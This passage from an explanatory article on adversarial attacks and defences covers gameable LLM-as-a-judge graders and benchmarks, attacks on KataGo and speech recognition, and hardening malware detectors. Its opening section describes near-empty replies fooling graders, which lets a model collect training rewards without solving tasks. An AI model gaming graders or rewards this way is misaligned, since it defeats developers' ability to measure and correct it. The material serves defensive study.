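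A developer could gain a lot of publicity from such a score. Anyone who read a few of the null model's answers would notice the cheating, but the paper warns that a developer could use a language model to write less obvious answers.

Graders can have a similar problem when they only have to decide whether an answer is correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that several graders accepted replies with almost no content. Developers also use graders' verdicts as rewards when training models to solve problems. A model that happened to produce such a reply could then earn rewards without solving anything, even though nobody had designed an attack.

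The paper's remedy is a set of retrained graders called Master-RM, which resisted the near-empty replies. The largest was 95.15% and 86.80% accurate on two public benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper concludes that developers can safely use these graders in training. The Go results are a reason for caution, because KataGo also learned to resist known attacks and then lost to new ones.

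Replacing the grader with fixed rules isn't an obvious solution, because a program that checks mathematical answers by rules was less accurate than the language models in the same tests. A larger language model may not help either. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on graders, reports that such failures happen partly because graders tend to solve the question themselves instead of assessing the answer they were given, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models.

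### What still limits the attacker?

An attacker who can submit anything is still limited to inputs the system accepts, and the rules of a game can exclude some attacks. In simulated sumo wrestling, another of Gleave and colleagues' games, a player who falls first loses immediately, so the attacker couldn't win by lying down and learned to kneel instead. Kneeling was very effective against one victim, which fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the attacker. Against two others, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did. The passing rule added to KataGo also made one attack impossible, and it barely changed the program's strength, but it didn't stop the cyclic attack.

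How the input reaches the system can also restrict the attacker. Carlini and colleagues' white-box sounds worked as audio files, but at first Sphinx couldn't recognise them when a loudspeaker played them. The researchers had to account for the loudspeaker and microphone, and a single command then took 32 hours to make. They tested it half a metre away in a quiet room. An attacker can reuse the finished recording on the same loudspeaker. The black-box commands stopped working when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres from the phone.

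Limits on queries help only if the attacker has to practise on the defender's own system. Anyone can download KataGo and play against a private copy, so nobody can count the attacker's practice games. Even a closed system may be vulnerable to attacks developed on a similar public one, as the expert's wins against other people's bots suggest. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that keep updating the victim while an attacker learns to beat it. Their attackers always faced a frozen program, so the experiments don't show how well this would work.

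Defenders can also check for unusual inputs. A classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the input, but not $p(x)$, how likely the input is to occur. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model that also estimated $p(x)$ could lower its confidence when that estimate was low. In 2014, no such model worked well enough on large photographs for them to test the idea.

Carlini and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish hidden commands from human speech. It caught 99.8% of the black-box commands and wrongly blocked 0.2% of genuine ones. If one command in 10,000 were an attack, it would block about 20 genuine commands for every hidden one. It caught only 69.3% of the white-box commands, which it hadn't seen in training. Carlini and colleagues hadn't designed either kind to avoid detection, so an attacker who tried to evade the detector might get more commands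 through.

Nguyen and colleagues instead retrained their networks with an extra class for meaningless images. On handwritten digits, they repeated this 15 times, until a quarter of the training images were meaningless, but the algorithm still found new images that the network confidently classified as digits. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But when they showed the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula, it put 45 of them in the class for meaningless images. It had learned to recognise how the pictures were made, so it might not catch meaningless images made in another way.

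## Does training against small perturbations protect against these attacks?

Mądry and colleagues trained their digit network against small changes to each pixel, but this gave it no protection when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background. Training on one kind of attack sometimes helps against another, however, so training against small changes might still help a malware detector. That would save the defender computing time, because realistic attacks, which produce something that could exist and still serves the attacker, can take thousands of times as long to compute as attacks that only adjust a list of numbers.

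Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether unrealistic examples, which are easier to generate, can replace realistic ones in training. They used seven datasets from three tasks: classifying text, detecting botnet traffic and detecting Windows malware.

### What a realistic example costs

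| Task | Cheap attack | Realistic attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 seconds | PWWS, 0.57 seconds | 3.8 |
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 seconds | TextFooler, 0.7 seconds | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | Projected gradient descent, 0.12 seconds | FENCE, 0.95 seconds | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | Projected gradient descent, 0.002 seconds | AIMED, 45.3 seconds | 22,650 |

AIMED is slow because it alters a real program, runs it in a sandbox to check that it still works, and repeats this many times. At the average speed in the table, 1,500 examples take about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with projected gradient descent. A defender can spend 19 hours on this once, but standard adversarial training repeats the attack on the training examples in every round.

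In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) estimated how long it would take to train a commercial antivirus product's model on real altered programs. The model reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox, and each run takes 150 seconds, so the training would take about seven years on their equipment. They edited the reports instead, allowing only edits that a working program could bring about, and finished in 45 hours. For example, an edit could add a file to the report or rename one, but the new name had to be used throughout. Unlike an attacker, a defender doesn't have to build a working program and needs only the features that such a program would have.

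These times don't include the work of designing the attack. Projected gradient descent comes with standard software libraries, but someone who knows the domain has to write down which changes are possible.

### Full protection, partial protection and none

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained each model on cheap examples or on the same number of realistic ones, then tested it against the realistic attack.

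| Dataset and test attack | Robust accuracy without hardening | After cheap examples | After realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics, TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
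| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

In the text experiments, TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". DeepWordBug changes characters instead, as in "pKorly executed comedy". Dyrmishi and colleagues call DeepWordBug unrealistic because a spelling checker filtered out 87.4% of its successful examples and only 7.3% of TextFooler's. But spammers do misspell words to get past filters, and a misspelt insult is still insulting. DeepWordBug's realism depends on whether the system corrects spelling before it classifies the text.

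The table also favors realistic training because the test uses the same attack as the training. The text experiments include a fairer comparison, which tests the models against PWWS, another attack that swaps in synonyms. Against PWWS, models trained on DeepWordBug gained 36% to 56% as much robust accuracy as models trained on TextFooler, depending on the dataset. Against TextFooler itself, they gained only 12% to 31% as much.

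The botnet result is the strongest evidence for training on examples that take little compute to generate. None of the examples from projected gradient descent were valid traffic, yet training on them stopped every FENCE attack. It also reduced the detector's ability to rank botnet traffic above normal traffic less than training on FENCE examples did. On the Virut data, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after training on projected gradient descent examples and to 71.9% after training on FENCE examples.

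Some of this success may be less impressive than it looks. The Rbot detector ranked only 63.5% of pairs correctly to begin with, compared with 50% for guessing. This ranking measure also doesn't count false alarms at the threshold a detector uses, so the perfect scores could come from flagging almost all traffic, as the tabular benchmark's botnet model did. FENCE may also be a weak test because it follows gradients, as projected gradient descent does. When *Constrained Adaptive Attack* tested other botnet detectors, its gradient attack had no effect, but a genetic search reduced one model's accuracy to zero.

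*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) defends the use of a norm ball for network traffic on different grounds, by assuming that traffic stays valid if no single feature changes by more than a fixed limit. But as with the loan-to-income ratio, small changes can make related features, such as the total number of bytes and the number of bytes per connection, contradict each other. The botnet result suggests that training on records with such contradictions can still help, even though the records are invalid.

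For Windows malware, training on the quickly generated examples did practically nothing to improve robustness. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a genetic search much like MOEVA, in one version that followed the rules relating the features and one that ignored them. Robust accuracy was 75.8% after training on examples from the first version and 75.4% after training on those from the second, slightly below the undefended model's 76.3%. The rule-following version was also slow, taking 36 seconds per example.

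Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found much the same with their antivirus model. An attacker who could make up to 1,000 edits to a report evaded the original model 73.8% of the time. Gradient-based adversarial training reduced this to 72.2%, while training on feasible edits reduced it to zero. Here too, the test allowed the same kinds of edit as the successful training. In *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings*, Galovic, Bosansky and Lisy (2021) also report that training malware classifiers on realistic altered file names made them significantly more robust than training on altered versions of a network's internal representation of the names.

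### Direction and aggressiveness

To explain why cheap training helped in some tasks, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the attacks made. If $\delta_u$ is the unrealistic change to an example and $\delta_r$ is the realistic change to the same example, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\delta_u, \delta_r) = \frac{\delta_u \cdot \delta_r}{\|\delta_u\|\,\|\delta_r\|}$$

This is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores how far each attack moves the example, so they defined a separate measure called aggressiveness:

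$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is straight-line distance, $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}$ is the attacked version, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest correctly classified example of the attacker's target class. For malware, $x^{nn}$ is the nearest harmless program that the detector recognises as harmless. An aggressiveness of 0.5 means that the attack moved the malware by half its original distance from that harmless program.

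| Dataset | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness of cheap attack | Aggressiveness of realistic attack | Benefit of cheap training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Negligible |

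Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that training on unrealistic examples, which are quicker to generate, helps if they move inputs in the same direction as realistic ones and about as far. The malware row fits this well. The unrealistic attack there hardly moved the programs, and in a different direction from AIMED, which moved them about 2,000 times as far.

But the two measures don't explain why training against small perturbations worked better for botnets than for text. On the Neris botnet data, FENCE was four times as aggressive as projected gradient descent, and the two attacks' directions were no closer than those of the text attacks. The two text attacks were almost equally aggressive, so if these measures explained the results, the training should have worked at least as well for text.

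The paper gives further reasons for each of these tasks. TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so DeepWordBug may have missed some weak spots. In the botnet data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Both explanations are plausible, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found them after seeing the results, and each comes from a single task. Their measure of spread also adds up distances over all of an attack's examples, so an attack with more successes would score higher even if its examples were no more spread out.

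With only three tasks, many other explanations are possible. The text model was a small language model trained once on ordinary examples and four times on attacked ones. The botnet model was a neural network with standard adversarial training, and the malware model was a random forest retrained on a fixed set of 1,500 attacked programs. Random forests have no usable gradients, so the low-compute gradient attack was computed on a separate neural network. Any of these differences might affect how well low-compute training works.

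AIMED's average aggressiveness is also doubtful. The published table lists its standard deviation as 0 and MoEvA2's as 629.34, although MoEvA2's average is only 0.02. The two standard deviations are probably swapped, in which case a few programs that moved extremely far may account for most of AIMED's average.

The malware experiment also doesn't separate the effect of realism from the effect of distance. MoEvA2's examples obeyed all the researchers' written rules and still didn't help. But they stayed close to the originals and changed only features that describe how often each byte occurs, whereas AIMED also changed features that describe the functions a program imports. Raising the distance limit for projected gradient descent above 0.1 didn't move its examples further, so nobody knows whether unrealistic examples as far away as AIMED's would have helped.

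More examples of the same kind made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the number of easily generated malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, and trained the text models on DeepWordBug for up to 20 rounds instead of five. They conclude that if a small number of easily generated examples doesn't help, no number will. A fourfold increase can't establish that, but a defender who sees no early benefit would probably do better to change the attack used in training than to run it for longer.

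### Features that malware has to keep

For PDF malware, the results differ between detectors. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied SL2013 and Hidost, which look at how the objects in a PDF are connected, and PDFRate, which uses the file's contents and general properties, such as its size and how often certain keywords appear. They tested PDFRate in its usual form and in a version that records only whether each feature is zero.

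Their cheap attack changes the feature vector directly. If $x_M$ is the vector of a malicious file and $f$ is the detector's score, which is higher for files that look more malicious, the attack looks for

$$\min_x \; f(x) + \lambda \|x - x_M\|_2^2$$

A small $\lambda$ lets the attack make large changes with little penalty. The study's main realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in the PDF itself, and uses a sandbox to check that the file is still malicious. The researchers retrained each detector repeatedly on either the first attack or EvadeML, then ran EvadeML on 100 new malicious files. The figures below are the shares of these files for which EvadeML failed.

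| Detector | No hardening | Cheap attack | Cheap attack, conserved features fixed | EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, usual form | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Training against small perturbations was enough to protect the usual form of PDFRate but left large gaps in the other two detectors' protection. Surprisingly, when PDFRate recorded only whether each feature was present (bottom row), it resisted every EvadeML attack without any adversarial training, and its accuracy on ordinary files barely changed. This may be because adding more copies of something already in the file no longer changes the features.

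The attack used in retraining can remove the feature that makes a file malicious. Suppose a detector adds 2 points if a PDF contains a script that launches the payload, subtracts 1 for each of two harmless features, and then subtracts 0.5. It reports malware if the total is above zero. A malicious file with the script and neither harmless feature is (1, 0, 0) and scores 1.5. The attack minimizes the score by removing the script and adding both harmless features, which gives (0, 1, 1) and a score of −2.5. Retraining then labels this vector malicious, although it describes a harmless file. A real attacker can still keep the script and add both harmless features, which gives (1, 1, 1) and a score of −0.5, so the malicious file gets through.

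Tong and colleagues therefore held conserved features fixed during the faster attack. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would stop the malware from working. In the example, holding the script feature fixed makes the attack produce (1, 1, 1), so the detector trains on the file it needs to catch. The detectors in the experiments weren't linear, so learning to flag (0, 1, 1) wouldn't guarantee that they also flagged (1, 1, 1).

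To find conserved features, the researchers deleted each object from a malicious PDF in turn and ran the result in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour survived, the object wasn't essential. They then replaced the remaining objects with ones from a harmless file and tested again. They combined the results from many files and dropped a feature if the files in which it was dispensable outnumbered those in which it was essential by at least three to one. This left eight conserved features out of 6,087 for SL2013, seven out of 961 for Hidost and four out of 135 for the simplified PDFRate.

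Holding these few features fixed raised the figure for SL2013 from 62% to 87% and for Hidost from 70% to 100%. It also reduced a side effect of the low-compute training, which had made the detectors noticeably worse at catching ordinary malware when set to raise very few false alarms.

The list of fixed features has to suit the detector. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, which an expert might choose first, SL2013 did even better, at 100%, but Hidost reached only 53%. A statistical method for picking useful features found only three of the eight features on the list for SL2013. Some features that reliably indicate malware, such as a missing author name, are easy for an attacker to change.

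The sandbox test also works only for features that are either present or absent. Tong and colleagues did not settle how to define a conserved feature when its values are continuous, as in most fraud data.

### Realistic training can be too narrow

Training detectors on EvadeML protected them very well against EvadeML but often failed against other attacks. Tong and colleagues tried MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add to a malicious file. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML caught none of MalGAN's examples. The detectors trained on the attack that needs little computation and keeps conserved features fixed caught all of them. Although MalGAN outputs feature vectors, Tong and colleagues counted its attacks as realistic because adding objects to a PDF is easy.

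Tong and colleagues also wrote an attack that disguised important keywords so that a faulty copy of PDFRate's feature extractor would miss them. A detector that used only the conserved features caught none of the disguised files. The simplified PDFRate caught 98% of them after training that took little compute and kept the conserved features fixed, even though the attack had hidden those features. Tong and colleagues call this surprising and don't fully explain it. Repeated training on many different changes may have taught the detector to also rely on other features.

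The strength of the search used in training matters even when two attacks can make the same changes. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, trained Android malware detectors against two attacks that transplant code from harmless apps. One was by Pierazzi and colleagues, and the other, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning to choose what to transplant. After training on REPLICANT, each attack succeeded less than 17% of the time. Training on the older attack left the model more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. The protection also weakened when the attacker could transplant code that the defender hadn't trained on.

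A defender therefore can't assume that training on a realistic attack will work better than training on a broad one that takes little compute. EvadeML could make more kinds of changes than most earlier PDF attacks, but it still covered only part of what an attacker could do.

### What should a defender measure?

Training against an attack that takes little compute is most likely to protect against a realistic attack if both change the same features, in the same direction and by a similar amount, and if the first attack leaves the payload intact. Knowing the task isn't enough to predict whether the training will work. For PDF malware, it depended on the detector's features. In their tabular benchmark, Simonetto and colleagues found that the benefit of adversarial training varied greatly between models on the same credit data.

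Checking the direction and aggressiveness requires some realistic examples. A defender who can make them can also attack the hardened model directly, which is a better test. Testing needs far fewer examples than training. At AIMED's average speed, attacking 100 programs takes about 75 minutes. If all 100 attacks fail, the attack's true success rate is probably below 3%.

Testing a hardened model requires running the attack again on that model. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues warn that old attacked examples give a misleading score, because the model may have learned patterns specific to the attacker that produced them, so they trained a new attacker from scratch for their final test. The results for MalGAN and REPLICANT suggest also testing with at least one attack that was not used in training.

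Reports of robust accuracy on malicious inputs should include the false-alarm rate at the threshold the detector will use. Tong and colleagues reported overall ranking scores above 99% for Hidost after training that took little compute, but its detection rate dropped significantly at false-alarm rates below 1%. An antivirus product that scans millions of harmless files would normally need a false-alarm rate in that range.

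It also makes sense to train a second model on a small set of realistic examples, because otherwise a defender could mistake a small gain from training on easily generated examples for the best available. For Windows malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues raised robust accuracy by 19 percentage points with 1,500 realistic examples, while 6,000 examples that were easier to generate had practically no effect.

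## Which defences suit attackers limited by cost or function?

Adversarial training uses example attacks, so it may not protect the model against attacks that the defender left out. A defender who knows which changes are easy for an attacker to make, and which would break the malware, can instead build some of that knowledge into the model.

### Scores that can only go up

Malware authors find it much easier to add content to a working program than to remove it. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues therefore built a detector whose maliciousness score never falls when a program gains a feature (*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, 2018).

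Write $x \le x'$ if no feature is lower in $x'$ than in $x$. The score $f$ is monotonic if $x \le x'$ implies $f(x) \le f(x')$. Suppose the detector reports malware at a score of $\tau$ or more, and it catches $x$. An attacker who can only add content ends up with some $x' \ge x$, so

$$f(x') \ge f(x) \ge \tau$$

and the detector catches $x'$ too. This holds however much the attacker adds, even if they know every parameter of the model.

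For example, a detector gives a program 2 points for encrypting the user's files, subtracts 1 for a help menu and 1 for a print function, and reports malware at 1 point or more. Ransomware that only encrypts files scores 2. If the attacker adds a help menu and a print function, the score drops to 0 and the detector doesn't report it. A monotonic detector can't subtract points for either addition, so the ransomware still scores at least 2.

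A monotonic detector would also flag a harmless backup program that encrypts files, even if the program has a help menu and a print function that would have led an ordinary detector to let it through. The monotonic detector ignores most evidence that a program is harmless, because attackers could fake it. It can still use evidence that is hard to fake, such as a digital signature from a trusted company. Incer and colleagues encode the signature as a feature that equals 1 when the signature is missing, so an attacker can easily raise the feature's value but not lower it.

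They reviewed 13 categories of features and kept all or part of eight. For example, they dropped the internet addresses a program contacts, because an attacker can swap one for another. They also replaced the separate features for each packing tool with a single feature for any packing tool, because an attacker can easily switch tools but usually has a reason for using one.

On Windows programs from 2011 to 2014, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of new malware on average, with false alarms on about 1% of harmless programs. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6%. Some of the difference comes from the dropped features and some from the monotonic rule. Incer and colleagues could recover most of the difference by raising an alarm whenever either detector did. One such pair caught 73% of the malware, including 56% that the monotonic detector caught and an attacker couldn't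 disguise by adding content. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, so an attacker might still disguise those programs that way.

Incer and colleagues relied on the proof and didn't attack their detector. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, attacked several monotonic Android detectors. They used a white-box version of the transplantation attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, adding up to 100 pieces of code to each app. The attack never succeeded against these detectors, but it succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against ten of the eleven existing detectors without the monotonic rule. Those success rates may be too high for real apps, because Herzog and colleagues calculated the effects on the features from existing records and didn't run the altered apps.

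The loss in detection performance was measured with F1, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Type of model | F1 without the monotonic rule | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Herzog and colleagues' set network | 48.1 | 38.4 |

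The monotonic set network, MalSets, starts by converting the text of each feature into numbers. A small network $\varphi$ processes each feature $s$ separately, and MalSets keeps only the largest value in each position $j$:

$$r_j = \max_{s \in S} \varphi_j(s), \qquad f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j r_j, \quad w_j \ge 0$$

where $S$ is the app's set of features. Adding a feature can't lower a maximum, so only the weights $w_j$ need a constraint, and $\varphi$ can be any network. In the ordinary neural network, every layer needed the constraint. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last one, the attack still always succeeded.

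MalSets can also read features that first appeared after training, while the other detectors used a fixed list of 10,000. This matters more under the monotonic rule, because a harmless app that has all the features of a piece of malware must score at least as high as that malware. With the fixed list, such an app existed for 32% of the malware, compared with 3% when the detector could read every feature.

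Monotonic scores also suit detectors that watch a program while it runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, new lines in the program's log can only raise the score, so later harmless activity can't cancel an alarm.

### Removing or replacing content

The proof doesn't cover an attacker who removes content. If the ransomware author encrypts files by another method, one the detector doesn't count, the score falls from 2 to 0. Microsoft gives the same caveat in its explanation of monotonic models. Herzog and colleagues left removal out of their tests and call it an open problem. Removal is a real possibility, though, since DroidBreaker hides some of an app's components as well as adding others.

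Substitution can also break the guarantee. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the example of an attacker who replaces the function call CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx. If the detector gives 2 points for each CreateFile and 0.5 for each CreateFileEx, each replacement lowers the score by 1.5. A feature that counts both calls together would not change.

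Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector is robust if its classifier is monotonic and the attacker's changes can't lower any feature. They also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. The converse is of limited use because its proof builds those features from the scores of a detector that is already robust.

Their system, ERDALT, tries to learn the processing from examples of attacks. It passes the features through a linear layer $L$ and then a monotonic network. If $\delta$ is the change in the features caused by one alteration of a program, training pushes $L$ towards

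$$L\delta \ge 0$$

for every $\delta$ in the examples. In the substitution example, $\delta = (-1, 1)$, and a layer that adds the two counts gives 0, which satisfies the condition. The detector is provably robust if the condition holds for every change that the attacker can make. With only 1,033 attacked programs to learn from, Gimenez and colleagues claim robustness in practice, not a guarantee.

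Eight black-box attacks ran for up to a minute each on 200 malicious Windows programs per detector. Ranking accuracy in the table is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one. EMBER is a standard set of a few thousand features.

| Detector | Ranking accuracy | Programs for which every attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
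| Monotonic network, EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT, EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest, EMBER features that no example attack lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| Monotonic network, 40 hand-picked features | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest, 40 hand-picked features | 94.6% | 98.5% |

The monotonic network did worse than the ordinary one on EMBER because many EMBER features can go down when a program grows. One group records the proportion of each byte value in the file, so adding bytes of one value lowers the proportions of the rest. A monotonic classifier trained on such features loses accuracy without guaranteeing that adding content to a program can't lower its malware score.

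An attacker without the source code would struggle to lower the 40 hand-picked features, such as the number of imported functions. With these features, the monotonic network's guarantee came with ranking accuracy about 25 points lower than that of an ordinary random forest, which the eight one-minute attacks hardly ever fooled. Many defenders would choose the random forest, though these attacks are a fairly gentle test and stronger ones could fool it much more often.

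### Trees with a limit for each direction

Many security features can move both ways, but at different costs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, rate the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The cheaper the change, the further the attacker may go. Feature $j$ of a record can then take any value in

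$$[\,x_j - l_j,\; x_j + h_j\,]$$

where $l_j$ and $h_j$ are the limits for lowering and raising it.

A decision tree sorts records by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. Suppose a spam filter counts the countries that a link's redirects pass through. Three harmless links pass through 1, 2 and 4 countries, and three spam links through 5, 6 and 9. An ordinary tree flags links with at least 5 countries and gets all six right. But if spammers can afford to cut the count by 2, the tree misses the spam links that had 5 and 6, and gets only four right. A tree that flags links with at least 3 countries wrongly flags the harmless link with 4, but it catches all the spam and gets five right with or without the attack.

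For each possible threshold, Chen and colleagues' training method finds the records that could cross it within their limits. It then places these records one at a time on whichever side makes the split look worse, and chooses the threshold whose split still looks best. Checking every combination would take too long, since 30 such records can fall on the two sides in about a billion ways.

Chen and colleagues tested this on links that spammers had posted on Twitter. Their attacker knew the whole model and used a solver to find the lowest-cost change that would fool it, with costs matched to the limits used in training. This is a strong test, but the solver can take up to an hour per example. Evading their best model cost 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinary one. Models trained with these limits could also be more accurate, and raise fewer false alarms, than models from an earlier method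 that used the same limit for every feature.

The 10.6 is a ratio of costs measured in the researchers' own units. If evading the ordinary filter costs one cent in domain names, evading the robust one costs about 11 cents, which might not deter an attacker. The method also ignores the attacker's total cost, unlike the utility-aware training of Kireev and colleagues.

Wider limits generally lowered accuracy and raised false alarms, and didn't always make the model more robust. Results were also poor in an experiment with equal limits on a different dataset, about engine misfires. A robust random forest scored 92.3% accuracy, but 90.5% of the test records belonged to one class and the model rarely predicted the other.

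### Unequal limits for neural networks

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, a paper from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, made a similar change to adversarial training for neural networks. They replaced the usual limit on the size of the change with

$$\|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix. If it simply gives one feature a weight of 1 and another a weight of 4, a limit of 1 allows the first to change by 1 or the second by 0.25. As with any norm, the limits are the same in both directions, unlike those of Chen and colleagues.

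Most of Erdemir and colleagues' choices of $\Omega$ don't describe the attacker's costs. Two allow larger changes to the features that matter most to the model's output. Others use Mahalanobis distance, which allows larger changes in directions where real records vary together. Only one, for Windows malware, relies on knowledge of the attack. The attacks they would test added bytes to a file and affected just three groups of features, so they allowed changes only to those groups, much as Tong and colleagues held conserved features fixed.

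That model generally did best on 9,000 attacked Windows programs. The version that used Mahalanobis distance, calculated from harmless programs, usually came close without knowledge of the attack. On credit data, every kind of unequal limit did better than equal ones against LowProFool, the attack by Ballet and colleagues. For malicious PDFs, the detector caught 11.1% of EvadeML's files after ordinary training, 87.4% after training with equal limits and 92.9% after training with Mahalanobis distance. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99.5% to 97.6% and 97.8% respectively.

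These tests don't show what happens when the attacker knows about the defence, because the attacked PDFs came from an existing collection and every credit model was tested on the same 155 altered applications.

Erdemir and colleagues also adapted two ways of producing certificates. One calculates bounds on the network's output over all allowed changes. The other, called randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and takes the majority result. The table gives the share of spam examples from Twitter that received a certificate.

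| Method and training | Region with equal limits | Region with Mahalanobis limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds, equal limits in training | 34.7% | 80.2% |
| Bounds, Mahalanobis limits in training | 43.0% | 81.3% |
| Smoothing, equal limits in training | 51.0% | 66.5% |
| Smoothing, Mahalanobis limits in training | 61.8% | 90.1% |

Within each column, the certificates cover the same kind of region, and training with Mahalanobis limits helped, though in one case by only about one point. The certificates on the right cover a different set of changes, so their higher figures don't by themselves mean better protection. Neither region matches the set of accounts a spammer could create.

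### A guarantee for compiled programs

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues defined the allowed changes by what an attacker can do to a program, with no limit on how far the result could be from the original. In their system, AutoRobust, a reinforcement-learning agent edits the report of a malicious program's behaviour one step at a time and earns a reward for evading the antivirus model. The defender adds the successful reports to the training data and repeats the attack on the retrained model. After a few rounds, the attack's success rate fell to zero.

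Their attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. The theoretical guarantee covers a defined list of changes to compiled programs, but not changes to the source code. That limit is realistic for a criminal who rents finished malware, but the malware's author has the source code and could rewrite the suspicious part. The hand-picked features of Gimenez and colleagues also rest on the assumption that the attacker doesn't change the source code.

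Tsingenopoulos and colleagues warn that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. They therefore recommend training on every change that the attacker could make and, if possible, on no others. Defenders need an accurate list of these changes from the start and have to update it when attackers find new ones.

### Old defences, better attack

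Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, suspected that earlier tests had made Android malware defences look stronger than they were. Each feature of these detectors is either 0 or 1, but gradient attacks produce values in between. If an attack raises ten features from 0 to 0.4, rounding to the nearest whole number sets them all back to 0 and restores the original app. The attack then fails, even if setting a few of those features to 1 would have evaded detection.

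Against an undefended network, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 49.5% of the time with the better of two standard rounding methods and every time with the researchers' own method. The researchers then designed an attack specifically for features of this kind and tried it on eight detectors.

Four of the defences add a second model to detect attacks. The new attack evaded both models more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changed features, and every time with 20. Two adversarially trained detectors resisted small changes better, but the attack succeeded against them 99.5% and 96.6% of the time with no limit on the changes.

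In an earlier evaluation, the strongest defence, a hybrid called PAD-SMA, kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 gradient attacks without limits (an attack success rate below 16.55%). The new attack succeeded 36.3% of the time with fewer than ten changes, 89.8% with up to 50 and 94.6% without a limit. PAD-SMA was also less accurate on harmless apps than the next best defence and took much more computation.

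Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed only feature vectors and assumed that an attacker could build apps that matched them. Some of these apps might not work, so the real success rate could be lower. But the earlier tests also used gradient attacks, so their results are still a good reason to distrust the earlier ones.

### Measures outside the model

Some of the protection in these studies comes from features that are expensive to fake. The Twitter filter uses the total geographic distance covered by a link's redirects. Chen and colleagues rate this distance as expensive to reduce because a spammer would have to move servers. Registering another domain name is cheaper than renting another server, so domain counts are weaker evidence.

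The feature Incer and colleagues' detector used most often was a reputation score from the security company Symantec, based on how many people's computers had already run the program. To fake a good score, an attacker would first have to install the malware on many machines. But few computers have run new software from honest developers either, so the score works best in combination with other features.

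A defender can also limit how often an attacker tests the detector. In experiments by Herzog and colleagues, an attacker who knew nothing about the features added random pieces of harmless code and saw only the detector's verdict after each one. Within 100 additions, this attacker evaded the non-monotonic detectors 62.3% of the time on average. A limit would therefore have to be well below 100 tests per app to make much difference, and DroidBreaker needed only ten tests. As with KataGo, the defender can't count tests on a copy that runs on the attacker's own computer.

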